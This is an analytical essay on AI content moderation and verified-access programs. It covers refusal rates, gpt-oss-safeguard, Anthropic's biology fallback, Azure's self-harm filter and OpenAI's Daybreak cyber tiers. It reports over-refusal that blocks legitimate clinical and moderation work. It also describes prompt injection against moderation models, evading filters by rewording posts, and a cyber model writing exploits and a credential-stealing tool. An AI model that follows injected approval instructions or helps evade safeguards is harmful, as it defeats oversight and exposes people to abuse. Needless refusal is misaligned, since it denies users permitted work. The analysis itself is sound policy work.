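Managed status is a partial check on identity and employer, because an account team knows what the customer does and whom to call if something goes wrong. But it probably also reflects how much a company spends. A large retailer that wants fewer blocked customer-service chats is likely to have an account team, while a five-person firm that moderates forums for abuse survivors probably doesn't. Jihadology's whitelist has a similar effect. Clinicians whose transcripts trip the filters also need managed status.

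### How often general models refuse to label

Several research teams have used general models to label harmful material and counted the refusals. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) reports the highest refusal rate, about 30%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, refused to say whether 144 of 487 memes were hateful.

Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the image from each refused meme again without its text to find out why the model had refused. The model refused half of these images, so in those cases the picture alone was enough to cause a refusal. They attribute the other refusals to the text, but this is less certain because the combination of text and image could also have caused them. Some of the refused memes were harmless, including a popular one of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. The paper's accuracy table is supposed to leave out refusals,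 but it adds up to all 487 memes, so the refusal count is more trustworthy than the accuracy figures.

Newer models refuse much less. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a refusal rate of 1.1% when labeling a sample of about 6,000 videos. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Claude's safety layer blocked 34 pairs, or 4.25% of the total.

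Those rates would be tolerable if the refusals were random, but Saffari and Pierri warn that they lead to an undercount of the most explicit harms. If a third of the videos were harmful and every refused video was among them, the refusals would hide about 3% of the harmful videos, probably including some of the worst.

Models can refuse more often when asked to produce text than when asked to label it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to rewrite hateful posts without the hate and reported refusal rates from 2.7% to 32.5% across nine models and three datasets. The rates were highest on the dataset that named the most social groups.

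Refusal rates can also change without warning. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on social issues. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, but GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, so a moderation team relying on a test from July would have had an outdated figure.

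A model can also answer but ignore the moderator's rules. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested models with rules for settings such as an esports chat and a shopping site, where anything not explicitly forbidden was allowed. The models often failed to adjust when the rules permitted something that their safety training treats as offensive. On a network with permissive rules, this is another form of false refusal, except that it harms the person who wrote the post. The answers counted as correct came largely from a committee of AI models, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the committee's. The study also excluded models with excessive refusal rates, so its comparison leaves out the models that would frustrate a moderator most.

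### A model that reads the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight moderation model available with about 20 billion or 120 billion parameters. Its license allows commercial use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the model with an ordinary classifier, which developers train on thousands of posts that people have labeled under some policy. The classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from those examples, so developers have to retrain it to change the rules.

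A moderator using gpt-oss-safeguard gives the model a written policy with each post. The model reasons through how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

For the post about old people, a job site could write a policy that forbids calls to exclude a group from employment but allows people to quote such calls to criticize them. If the model misapplies the exception, the moderator can find the mistake in its reasoning and fix the policy's wording the same afternoon. No cloud filter blocks the post before the model can review it, and no one outside the company sees it.

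The published accuracy figures make the models look worse than they are, because the scoring was strict. In its technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), OpenAI describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 43.2% for GPT-5 in reasoning mode and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

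If a model is right with probability a on each of k policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of them right with probability aᵏ. A score of 46.3% would then mean about 86% accuracy per policy if there were five policies, or 93% if there were ten. OpenAI didn't publish the number of policies, so five and ten are only examples.

OpenAI also reported *F1 scores*, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags). On the company's 2022 moderation dataset, both sizes scored 82.9%. The ordinary gpt-oss models they came from scored 80.4% and 78.7%, so the extra training improved the scores only modestly on this dataset.

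OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and takes a lot of computing power to run on all content. OpenAI's own systems first use small classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

A poster can try to get past a moderation model by adding an instruction that tells it to approve the post. OpenAI tested its models on a similar trick, in which a user tries to override the operator's instructions. The smaller moderation model passed 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for ordinary gpt-oss-20b. The test used chats, so the rate in real moderation may differ, but a network that relies on the model should test the attack itself.

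### What has followed by late 2026

gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text, which rules out memes. A newer open model, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, also accepts a written policy but can handle images and several languages. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), it can cite the categories that a post violates before giving its verdict, which would help a moderator answer an appeal. Mistral's Shieldstral, with only three billion parameters, also reads a policy but gives a one-word verdict.

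The company Reflection took the opposite approach with Iris Content Guard, released in November 2026. The model scores each item from 0 to 1 in 14 fixed categories, without reading a policy or writing text. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared the model with other open models, allowing each to flag at most 5% of harmless items.

| Model | Follows a written policy | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Computing cost (Iris = 1) |
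|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | No | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| Shieldstral | Yes | 40.4% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general model) | Yes | 66.1% | 39.5% | 14.2 |

The low figures for answers partly reflect the 5% limit. Reasoning models tend to give scores near one extreme or the other, so few scores are borderline, and a stricter threshold loses many correct detections. With a 10% limit, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 67.4% of harmful answers. Reflection also tested its own model on its own benchmark, using the policy it had trained the model on. The test items were English conversations with AI assistants, which differ from posts on a social network.

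*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky, which the researchers labeled by hand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, scored an F1 of 0.60, the open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.52, and Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. These scores depend on only about 27 rule-breaking posts, so small differences between them mean little.

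The specialized models did poorly on the same sample. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the posts, and only 7% of those broke the rules. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta with its own built-in categories, did worse than the general model it was based on, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard.

This seems to conflict with *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 moderation systems and found that the best specialized ones detected harm as well as the best general models and ran about five times faster. But *BELLS-O* deliberately left out borderline cases, and it tested requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. A specialized model can be excellent at spotting a request for bomb instructions and still be bad at deciding whether a rude joke breaks Bluesky's rules.

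Because bad posts are rare, false alarms are a serious problem even for a good model. If 27 posts in 1,000 break the rules, a model that flags 5% of harmless posts will flag about 49 of them. Even if it catches 80% of the bad ones, only about 22 of its 71 flags will be right.

Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed enforcement rules to the prompt helped, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged. But cost is still an obstacle for a large network. Labeling the 4,000 posts with Gemini cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, labeling the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected from Bluesky over ten months would cost about $14 million. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with images per minute, so keeping up with Bluesky would take more than 50 copies running nonstop. A network of that size would probably do what OpenAI does and use a cheap classifier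 to choose which posts to send to the expensive model.

### Why nobody has to apply

OpenAI lets anyone download gpt-oss-safeguard without asking who they are or what they want it for. This is reasonable because H in the earlier inequality is small. The model is meant to return a label and reasoning about a post that the user already has, which gives an attacker little help. People can also use it as an ordinary chatbot, and in OpenAI's tests the smaller version gave somewhat more unsafe answers than gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b was already available to download, so the additional risk is limited.

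The more plausible misuse is evasion. A recruiter for an extremist group could run the same moderation model at home and rewrite a post until it passes. An identity check at the download page would do little to prevent this, since the files can be copied. A network can make such testing less reliable by keeping its detailed rules private, as Bluesky does with the instructions for its human moderators, because the recruiter would then be testing posts against a different policy from the one the network uses.

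## Clinicians, and the choice between better filters and verified status

Clinical software on Microsoft's Azure cloud passes through the same filters as content moderation, and psychiatric notes can trigger the self-harm filter. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Müller (2025) wrote that this happened to a company that sold transcription software to doctors. Müller's company wanted to offer the software to psychologists and psychiatrists too, but the filter blocked phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions". The company couldn't leave these phrases out, because a clinician who asks a patient about suicide has to record the answer even when it is no.

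Müller had already customized the filters and asked for an exemption covering self-harm. Microsoft's support staff said they had forwarded the request, but the blocks continued. Two forum moderators, one of them on Microsoft's external staff, then listed the evidence that Microsoft would expect:

- a risk assessment that follows guidance from NIST, the US standards agency
- a *business associate agreement*, the contract that US health privacy law requires before a company handles patient records for a clinician
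- sign-in controls that verify each clinician and keep everyone else out
- logs of who handled each transcript
- a procedure for patient consent
- encrypted storage and rules on how long to keep the data
- examples of the blocked phrases

Only the sign-in controls and the blocked phrases have much to do with whether lifting the filter would be dangerous. The other items mostly protect patients' privacy, which the company would have to do even with the filter on. The list comes from the moderators, not from a published standard, and the thread doesn't show the outcome. A company that supplied everything might still be turned down because it lacked managed status, as other Azure applicants were.

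The moderators' workarounds were weak. One was to have a clinician approve each transcript before the language model saw it, but the filter would still block the transcript unless the clinician also cut the offending words. Another was to put a label at the top of each note saying that an authenticated clinician in psychiatry had written it. The moderator admitted that this might not work, and it probably shouldn't, because anyone can type such a label.

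The staff moderator explained that the system can't reliably tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. But "no self-injury intentions" is a plain denial, and a more accurate classifier could allow it without knowing who wrote it. Müller was asking for an exemption from what looks like a classifier error. The alternative is to fix the classifier, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026.

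### Why Fable 5 handed over questions about symptoms

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all questions about biology because its tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the safeguards. That would also have delayed access for users in other fields.

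When a classifier detects a restricted biology task in the request or the answer, the system doesn't refuse but sends the request to a less capable model, which answers it. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 by August.

A fallback usually disrupts an honest user's work much less than a refusal does. Someone asking what a high potassium reading means would probably get a good answer from either model. But the handover didn't always go smoothly. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task. In Anthropic's tests on two benchmarks of office and computer work, Fable 5 scored zero on the tasks that triggered its safeguards, which suggests that no other model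 finished them.

Questions about symptoms and lab results triggered fallbacks because the first classifier covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic divides biology requests into clearly harmful ones, dual-use ones, a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless, and clearly harmless ones. The company meant to block the first three groups, but at launch the margin was so wide that it included ordinary medical questions.

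To narrow it, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules that separate restricted from allowed content, and described the harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. The August update let Fable 5 answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks.

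### Reading the 85% figure

Anthropic reported that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. If that figure counts every fallback and people kept asking the same mix of questions, at least 85% of the fallbacks at launch came from requests that Fable 5 now answers. Most of what the first classifier caught would then be harmless by Anthropic's later standards.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* defined the figure more narrowly, as an 85% drop in how often the classifiers fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Total fallbacks could have dropped by much less, because this definition excludes requests from professional researchers. Neither version includes a starting rate. If the launch classifier caught 95 of every 100 everyday medical questions, about 14 would still fall back after the update, enough for a nurse who used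 the model all day to notice.

Anthropic published much less about how the new classifier handles dangerous requests. It checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't give a miss rate. This is a serious gap because a higher cutoff could explain some of the drop in false alarms, and it would also let more attackers through. Anthropic's description of the retraining suggests instead that the classifier makes finer distinctions, though its diagram also shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use requests.

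Even a low miss rate can matter against a patient attacker. If the classifier missed one dangerous request in 50, someone who reworded a request 50 times would get through about once on average, unless account monitoring caught them first. Anthropic may have decided that publishing the real miss rate would help attackers plan. Without that figure, outsiders can judge how much the update helped honest users but not how much it reduced safety.

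For most clinicians, the new classifier probably did more than a verification program could have. A nurse in Lagos, a medical student in Ohio and a patient puzzled by a blood test all benefited at once, without having to submit a license. Verifying them would have prevented little harm, since an answer about a lab result can do almost none.

The remaining restrictions are harder to remove with better filters. Fable 5 still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design instead of answering them, which rules it out for professional biology research and drug development. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and an attacker might ask for the same instructions in the same words. Anthropic has therefore turned to verified access for this work.

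Toxicology's place on the list is awkward for clinicians, because treating an overdose is applied toxicology. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to support clinical work, but it didn't explain in its announcement which questions about poisons count as clinical and which as dual-use research.

### What a medical license unlocks

OpenAI already checks clinicians' licenses for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product launched on April 22, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians*, and is free for verified clinicians in the United States. Applicants need a ChatGPT account, a National Provider Identifier (the number the US government assigns to healthcare providers) and a license that an outside company can verify. Anyone can look up a doctor's identifier in a public register, so the check depends on how well the outside company confirms that the applicant is that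 doctor.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists what members get:

- search of medical sources, with citations
- research reports on the medical literature
- ready-made prompts and workflows
- help with notes, referral letters and insurance paperwork
- credits toward continuing medical education
- the option to sign a business associate agreement as an individual

OpenAI also promises not to train its models on what members submit.

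The list doesn't include reduced refusals. A psychiatrist can sign the agreement and submit a transcript of a patient talking about abuse, but the agreement covers how the record is handled, not whether a safeguard will block it. OpenAI may have made the model more willing to discuss sensitive clinical subjects without advertising the change, but even then clinicians would have no commitment to rely on.

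The product would also have been of little use to Müller's customers. It is open to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Psychiatrists qualify as physicians, but psychologists don't qualify, and neither do social workers or counselors, who hear many disclosures of abuse and self-harm. OpenAI plans to expand to other countries, but Müller needed a model that software could call automatically, and ChatGPT for Clinicians is a workspace for one person.

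### How life scientists get access

OpenAI loosens safeguards for biology, but it vets institutions instead of checking individual licenses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and planned work. For approved institutions, the models can answer dual-use questions in more detail, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and keeps monitoring the accounts. Institutions request an application through their account representative, so a laboratory without one has no obvious way to apply.

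In April 2026 OpenAI added GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biology and drug discovery. It launched as a preview, and only qualified enterprise customers in the US could apply. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out three principles: the organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, govern it well, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. On September 11, 2026, OpenAI ended the preview and opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide.

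OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the preview, required organizations to have procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. They had to limit access to people with a defined need, remove it promptly when the need ended, and protect accounts against takeover. The person who submitted the form also had to pass a government ID check. OpenAI may have changed these requirements since the preview ended.

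Much of this makes the institution responsible for continuing checks after OpenAI has approved it. That is sensible, because a university learns that a researcher has left long before OpenAI does. But it works only if the university acts on what it learns, and the published criteria include no mention of later inspections to confirm that it does.

GPT-Rosalind's advantage over OpenAI's general models was uneven at first. It beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of laboratory research skills. The clearest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments, which is useful in almost any molecular biology laboratory and also to someone altering a pathogen. OpenAI has kept updating the model, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes tests of virology troubleshooting and of how coronaviruses enter cells. In May, OpenAI extended access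 to vetted developers of biological defenses and to US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

Anthropic took longer to let biologists apply for its strongest models. In late August it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models, although projects in a grant program for rare diseases could be eligible for exemptions from the classifiers. It then set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Researchers could later apply for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards for vetted users.

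| Program | Who can apply | What the provider checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Four licensed professions in the US | Provider number and license | Clinical search, templates, a privacy agreement |
| OpenAI's special access program | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety, security, intended use | More detailed dual-use answers |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations worldwide | Public benefit, governance, access controls | A specialized biology model |
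| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science researchers | Vetting developed with the US government | Looser biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |

Approval makes little difference outside the restricted fields. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Verified users also accept more monitoring. By default, customers who use Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. They can instead use a newer system that stores the data and runs the monitoring on their own servers. A hospital laboratory that works with patient data would probably need the newer system.

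Institutional vetting can't establish what a scientist intends. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026) counted five such cases in *Anthropic report*. Real credentials would have helped these users pass an identity check.

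### Self-harm, overdose and abuse

Verification suits virology partly because most people with a good reason to ask for a detailed virology protocol work in a laboratory, so a program for laboratories can in principle reach most honest users. Questions about self-harm, overdose and abuse come from a much wider group, and a layperson's question may match a clinician's word for word. The person asking may be a father who has found an empty pill bottle in his daughter's room, a woman who wants to know whether her partner's slow breathing after taking opioids is an emergency, or a survivor of abuse who wants help writing a statement for the police.

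Suppose that of 10,000 people asking about an overdose, 300 are licensed clinicians, 9,500 are patients, relatives and others with ordinary reasons, and 200 are thinking of harming themselves. If a model answers only clinicians, it withholds the information from the 200, but also from about 97% of the people with legitimate reasons. The real proportions are surely different, but clinicians would have to be a large share of those asking before a license check did more good than harm. The father also has no time to apply for verification.

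The risk also differs from the one in biology, where the provider worries about a user who wants to hurt other people, and a background check gives some evidence about that. With self-harm, the user may be the person in danger, and a medical license shows that a doctor was trained but not whether they are currently mentally well.

The type of answer seems a better basis for deciding what a model should provide than the type of person asking. Transcribing or summarizing what a patient said about suicide adds no dangerous information, so clinicians, carers and patients should all be able to use a model for it. The same goes for the warning signs of an overdose and advice on when to call an ambulance. A precise classifier could allow both kinds of answer for everyone.

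The case for a license check is strongest for details of methods and lethal amounts. An emergency doctor has reasons to want a figure that an AI provider would rather not give to a stranger. But doctors can already get it from drug references and poison control centers, so the gain from unlocking it in a chatbot is modest. A model can also answer in part, telling anyone who asks about an overdose which signs need urgent treatment and how to get help, without giving a lethal amount. That answer would serve the father and might also help someone in crisis.

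Anthropic's update concerned biology, so it is only indirect evidence that better classifiers would work here. Self-harm may be harder to classify, because the same sentence can be a nurse's routine question or a sign that a teenager is in crisis, and the rest of the conversation may not show which. A provider that loosened its self-harm classifier would need to measure how often the classifier missed people in danger, as well as how many clinical notes it stopped blocking.

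Verification makes more sense for a system like Müller's, where the software company signs in each clinician and the model only turns dictation into notes. Patients don't chat with the model, so there is no vulnerable user for the filter to protect. Microsoft could check the company once and lift the self-harm filter for that task alone, which would help psychologists as well as psychiatrists. The exemption should end if the company opens the product to patients, because the person typing might then be the one at risk.

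## Threat analysts and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Retraining can teach a classifier that "no self-injury intentions" is a denial, but it can't help when an analyst and an attacker ask the same question about the same malware. OpenAI handles such cases through Trusted Access for Cyber, a verified-access program for security work. The program began in February 2026, and its rules have changed several times since. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

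### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI started the program on February 5, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work unattended for hours or days. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of judging a user's intent with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Individuals could verify their identity, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorization.

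In April, OpenAI added tiers and gave the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less often. The model could also help *reverse-engineer* compiled programs, which means working out what they do without their source code. Malware analysts need this constantly because they seldom have the source code. In its announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and prefers objective criteria that it can automate, such as identity checks. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the announcement difficult to follow.

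By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differed. A user asked for working exploit code for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but then refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for doing so and used it to break into a test server.

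OpenAI introduced its two current tiers on August 10. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for ordinary defensive work, including malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people who develop exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many requests about advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login, each setup completed.

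| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result hardly changed because the model's training still made it refuse. This is a demanding test of Blue, since OpenAI recommends Red for advanced work of this kind. A malware analyst would learn more from a completion rate for malware analysis, which OpenAI didn't include.

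The 95% also has a downside. One of OpenAI's sample prompts was a request for a Mac program that decrypts the cookies saved in Chrome without triggering the system's security prompts. Thieves can use such a program to get into other people's accounts. The prompt, as OpenAI printed it, didn't mention authorization, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it. At this tier, OpenAI relies mostly on choosing the right customers and monitoring what they do.

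### Why the newest models require Red

OpenAI lists which models answer more dual-use requests at each tier. The rules below are those of late November 2026.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
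| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Astra's abilities are the likely reason for the dividing line, which the help page doesn't explain. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top rating in its framework for dangerous abilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one step lower. The security firm Irregular tested the new model with OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

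In the earlier inequality, a stronger model raises both H, the harm done by answering a dishonest person, and B, the good done by answering an honest one. If both grew by the same factor, the acceptable share of dishonest users would stay the same and the stricter tier would be pointless. Requiring Red makes sense if H grows faster than B, which is plausible for exploits because one attacker can use the same exploit on thousands of systems before their owners install a fix.

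GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, has the tightest restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities in OpenAI's tests, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first gave it to a small group of Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limited initial release to concern that attackers could use the model to supercharge cyberattacks.

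OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, so the boundary may move again. For now, a Blue user outside a Red-approved organization has to choose between a stronger model that refuses more and a weaker one that refuses less.

### Why individuals stop at Blue

In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. By late November, only businesses could apply for Red, though a few individuals had access as exceptions. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't explain the change.

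Under the exception in the table, a person with only Blue access gets reduced refusals on Astra if their employer's workspace has Red approval, but not if they work alone. OpenAI therefore seems to want an organization behind the user, with administrators who can remove people, a login system it controls and enough money to pay for damage. This is reasonable, but it shuts out independent researchers and is hard to reconcile with the April promise to avoid deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.

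Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where the program is available. They also have to secure their account before the identity check can start. The company Persona carries out that check, which includes a government ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that it also covers additional signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI's support staff can't override a rejection or explain the checks behind it. By contrast, the Dutch team that failed to get vetted status under EU law learned which conditions it had missed.

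### From application to answer

Suppose an analyst at a hospital group finds an unknown program on a file server and wants to know how it survives a restart, what it steals and how to remove it.

The hospital group already uses ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The analyst can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organization, its security capabilities, the tasks it wants help with and the workspace it will use. One application covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which lets a customer's own software use the models.

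According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona next emails the hospital's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI then reviews whether the hospital is eligible and suitable. The analyst may never have to show OpenAI an ID, because this route mainly checks the employer. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI emails the administrator if it approves the hospital for Blue.

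The analyst still has no new access. Under OpenAI's instructions, the administrator leaves Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings and turns Blue on for a particular role, which the hospital can give to its security team alone. The change takes effect in about ten minutes. For the API, an owner of the organization's account enables Blue for a named project instead.

Finally, the analyst opens Codex, picks GPT-6 Sol and switches on the Daybreak toggle, which is off by default. An API user sets a field in the request instead. Until then, standard safeguards apply, even though OpenAI and the administrator have both granted access. Once Daybreak is on, the model should answer all three questions, since malware analysis is among Blue's main uses. It could still refuse if the analyst asked for a new variant of the malware to test whether the hospital's antivirus would catch it.

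Blue has no effect if the analyst forgets the toggle or picks GPT-6.2 Astra because it is newer, and the analyst may then mistake a refusal for a judgment on the request. OpenAI suggests first testing the setup with the React exploit from its May demonstration, but a refusal could still come from a wrong setting, an old key or a real limit on what the model will do.

The user can switch the toggle on for any request, so it proves nothing about them. Its main benefit is probably that weaker safeguards apply only when the user chooses them, so the analyst's ordinary office work keeps the standard ones. It also shows OpenAI which requests the user regards as security work, and this might help with monitoring.

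### Passkeys, projects and addresses

To guard against account takeover, OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that stays on a small physical device. A fake login page can't steal the passkey the way it could steal a password.

OpenAI says members of Trusted Access for Cyber need two secure ways to sign in, and at least one must be a qualifying physical key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When a member registers a new key, OpenAI checks signed information from the device to confirm the key's model. OpenAI announced this rule for September 1, 2026, but its help page later gave existing members until October 1.

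Someone who removes the key from the account or turns off the required security settings can lose access. They have to fix the settings, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A member who has lost every way to sign in needs a recovery key and must wait 48 hours, and one who has lost the recovery keys too may never get the account back. These strict recovery rules prevent an attacker from talking support staff into resetting the login, but they don't protect against theft of the token that keeps a user signed in after the passkey check.

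Organizations must instead use single sign-on for Red, in which employees log in through the employer's own system. This lets the hospital cut off a departing analyst by closing one account. API access needs separate protection because software calls the model with a secret key and can't touch a physical device. OpenAI limits each key to a project that must handle only approved internal work.

GPT-6 Cyber normally requires an *address allowlist* too. The model accepts API requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered, so someone who copies the key to another computer can't use it there. The onboarding guide lists this requirement only for GPT-6 Cyber, so a stolen key to a Blue project might work from anywhere unless the customer has added its own restrictions.

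### Work for customers, and stored data

Customers may not resell Daybreak access, build it into a product or pass other people's requests through it. This is presumably because OpenAI has checked the customer, such as a hospital, but knows nothing about the people the customer might sell access to.

The internal-use rule is awkward for security consultancies, which employ many malware analysts. OpenAI allows customers to analyze systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. A consultancy could therefore break the rules by examining a client's server as a paid service, even with the client's written permission.

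Through a separate partner program, OpenAI lets approved partners build limited capabilities into products, or have their own trained staff use the models and give customers the results. The second arrangement seems well suited to malware analysis, since the client usually wants a report and doesn't need to use the model directly. The firm has to apply separately and develop its safeguards with OpenAI before launch.

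Approval also doesn't include zero data retention, which the hospital has to request separately. The hospital's sample might contain patient records that the malware had copied, so before the analyst submits anything, the hospital should settle what OpenAI will store and confirm that zero data retention covers the part of the API the analyst will use.

Zero data retention also weakens the monitoring that OpenAI relies on when it loosens safeguards. In April, OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits on use with zero data retention. For GPT-6 Cyber, projects with zero data retention generally need Private Safety Processing, a system that presumably lets OpenAI look for misuse without keeping the data in the usual way.

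### What organizations sign

An organization that joins must accept a participant addendum, which adds terms to its ordinary contract. The August 2026 version requires the customer to guarantee that its application is accurate and to report any material change. Failure to do so is a serious breach of contract. These terms partly address the problem of employer information becoming outdated, but they rely on the customer to report changes.

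Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorized work. The addendum bans "Cyber Abuse", which includes malware, evasion, stealing credentials and moving through a network after a break-in. It exempts malware analysis and authorized testing if they don't enable real-world harm. That condition is vague because malware analysis is itself dual-use. OpenAI's November help page gives a clearer test, under which dual-use work counts as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorization or goes beyond it.

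OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. The customer must report suspected misuse immediately and is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials.

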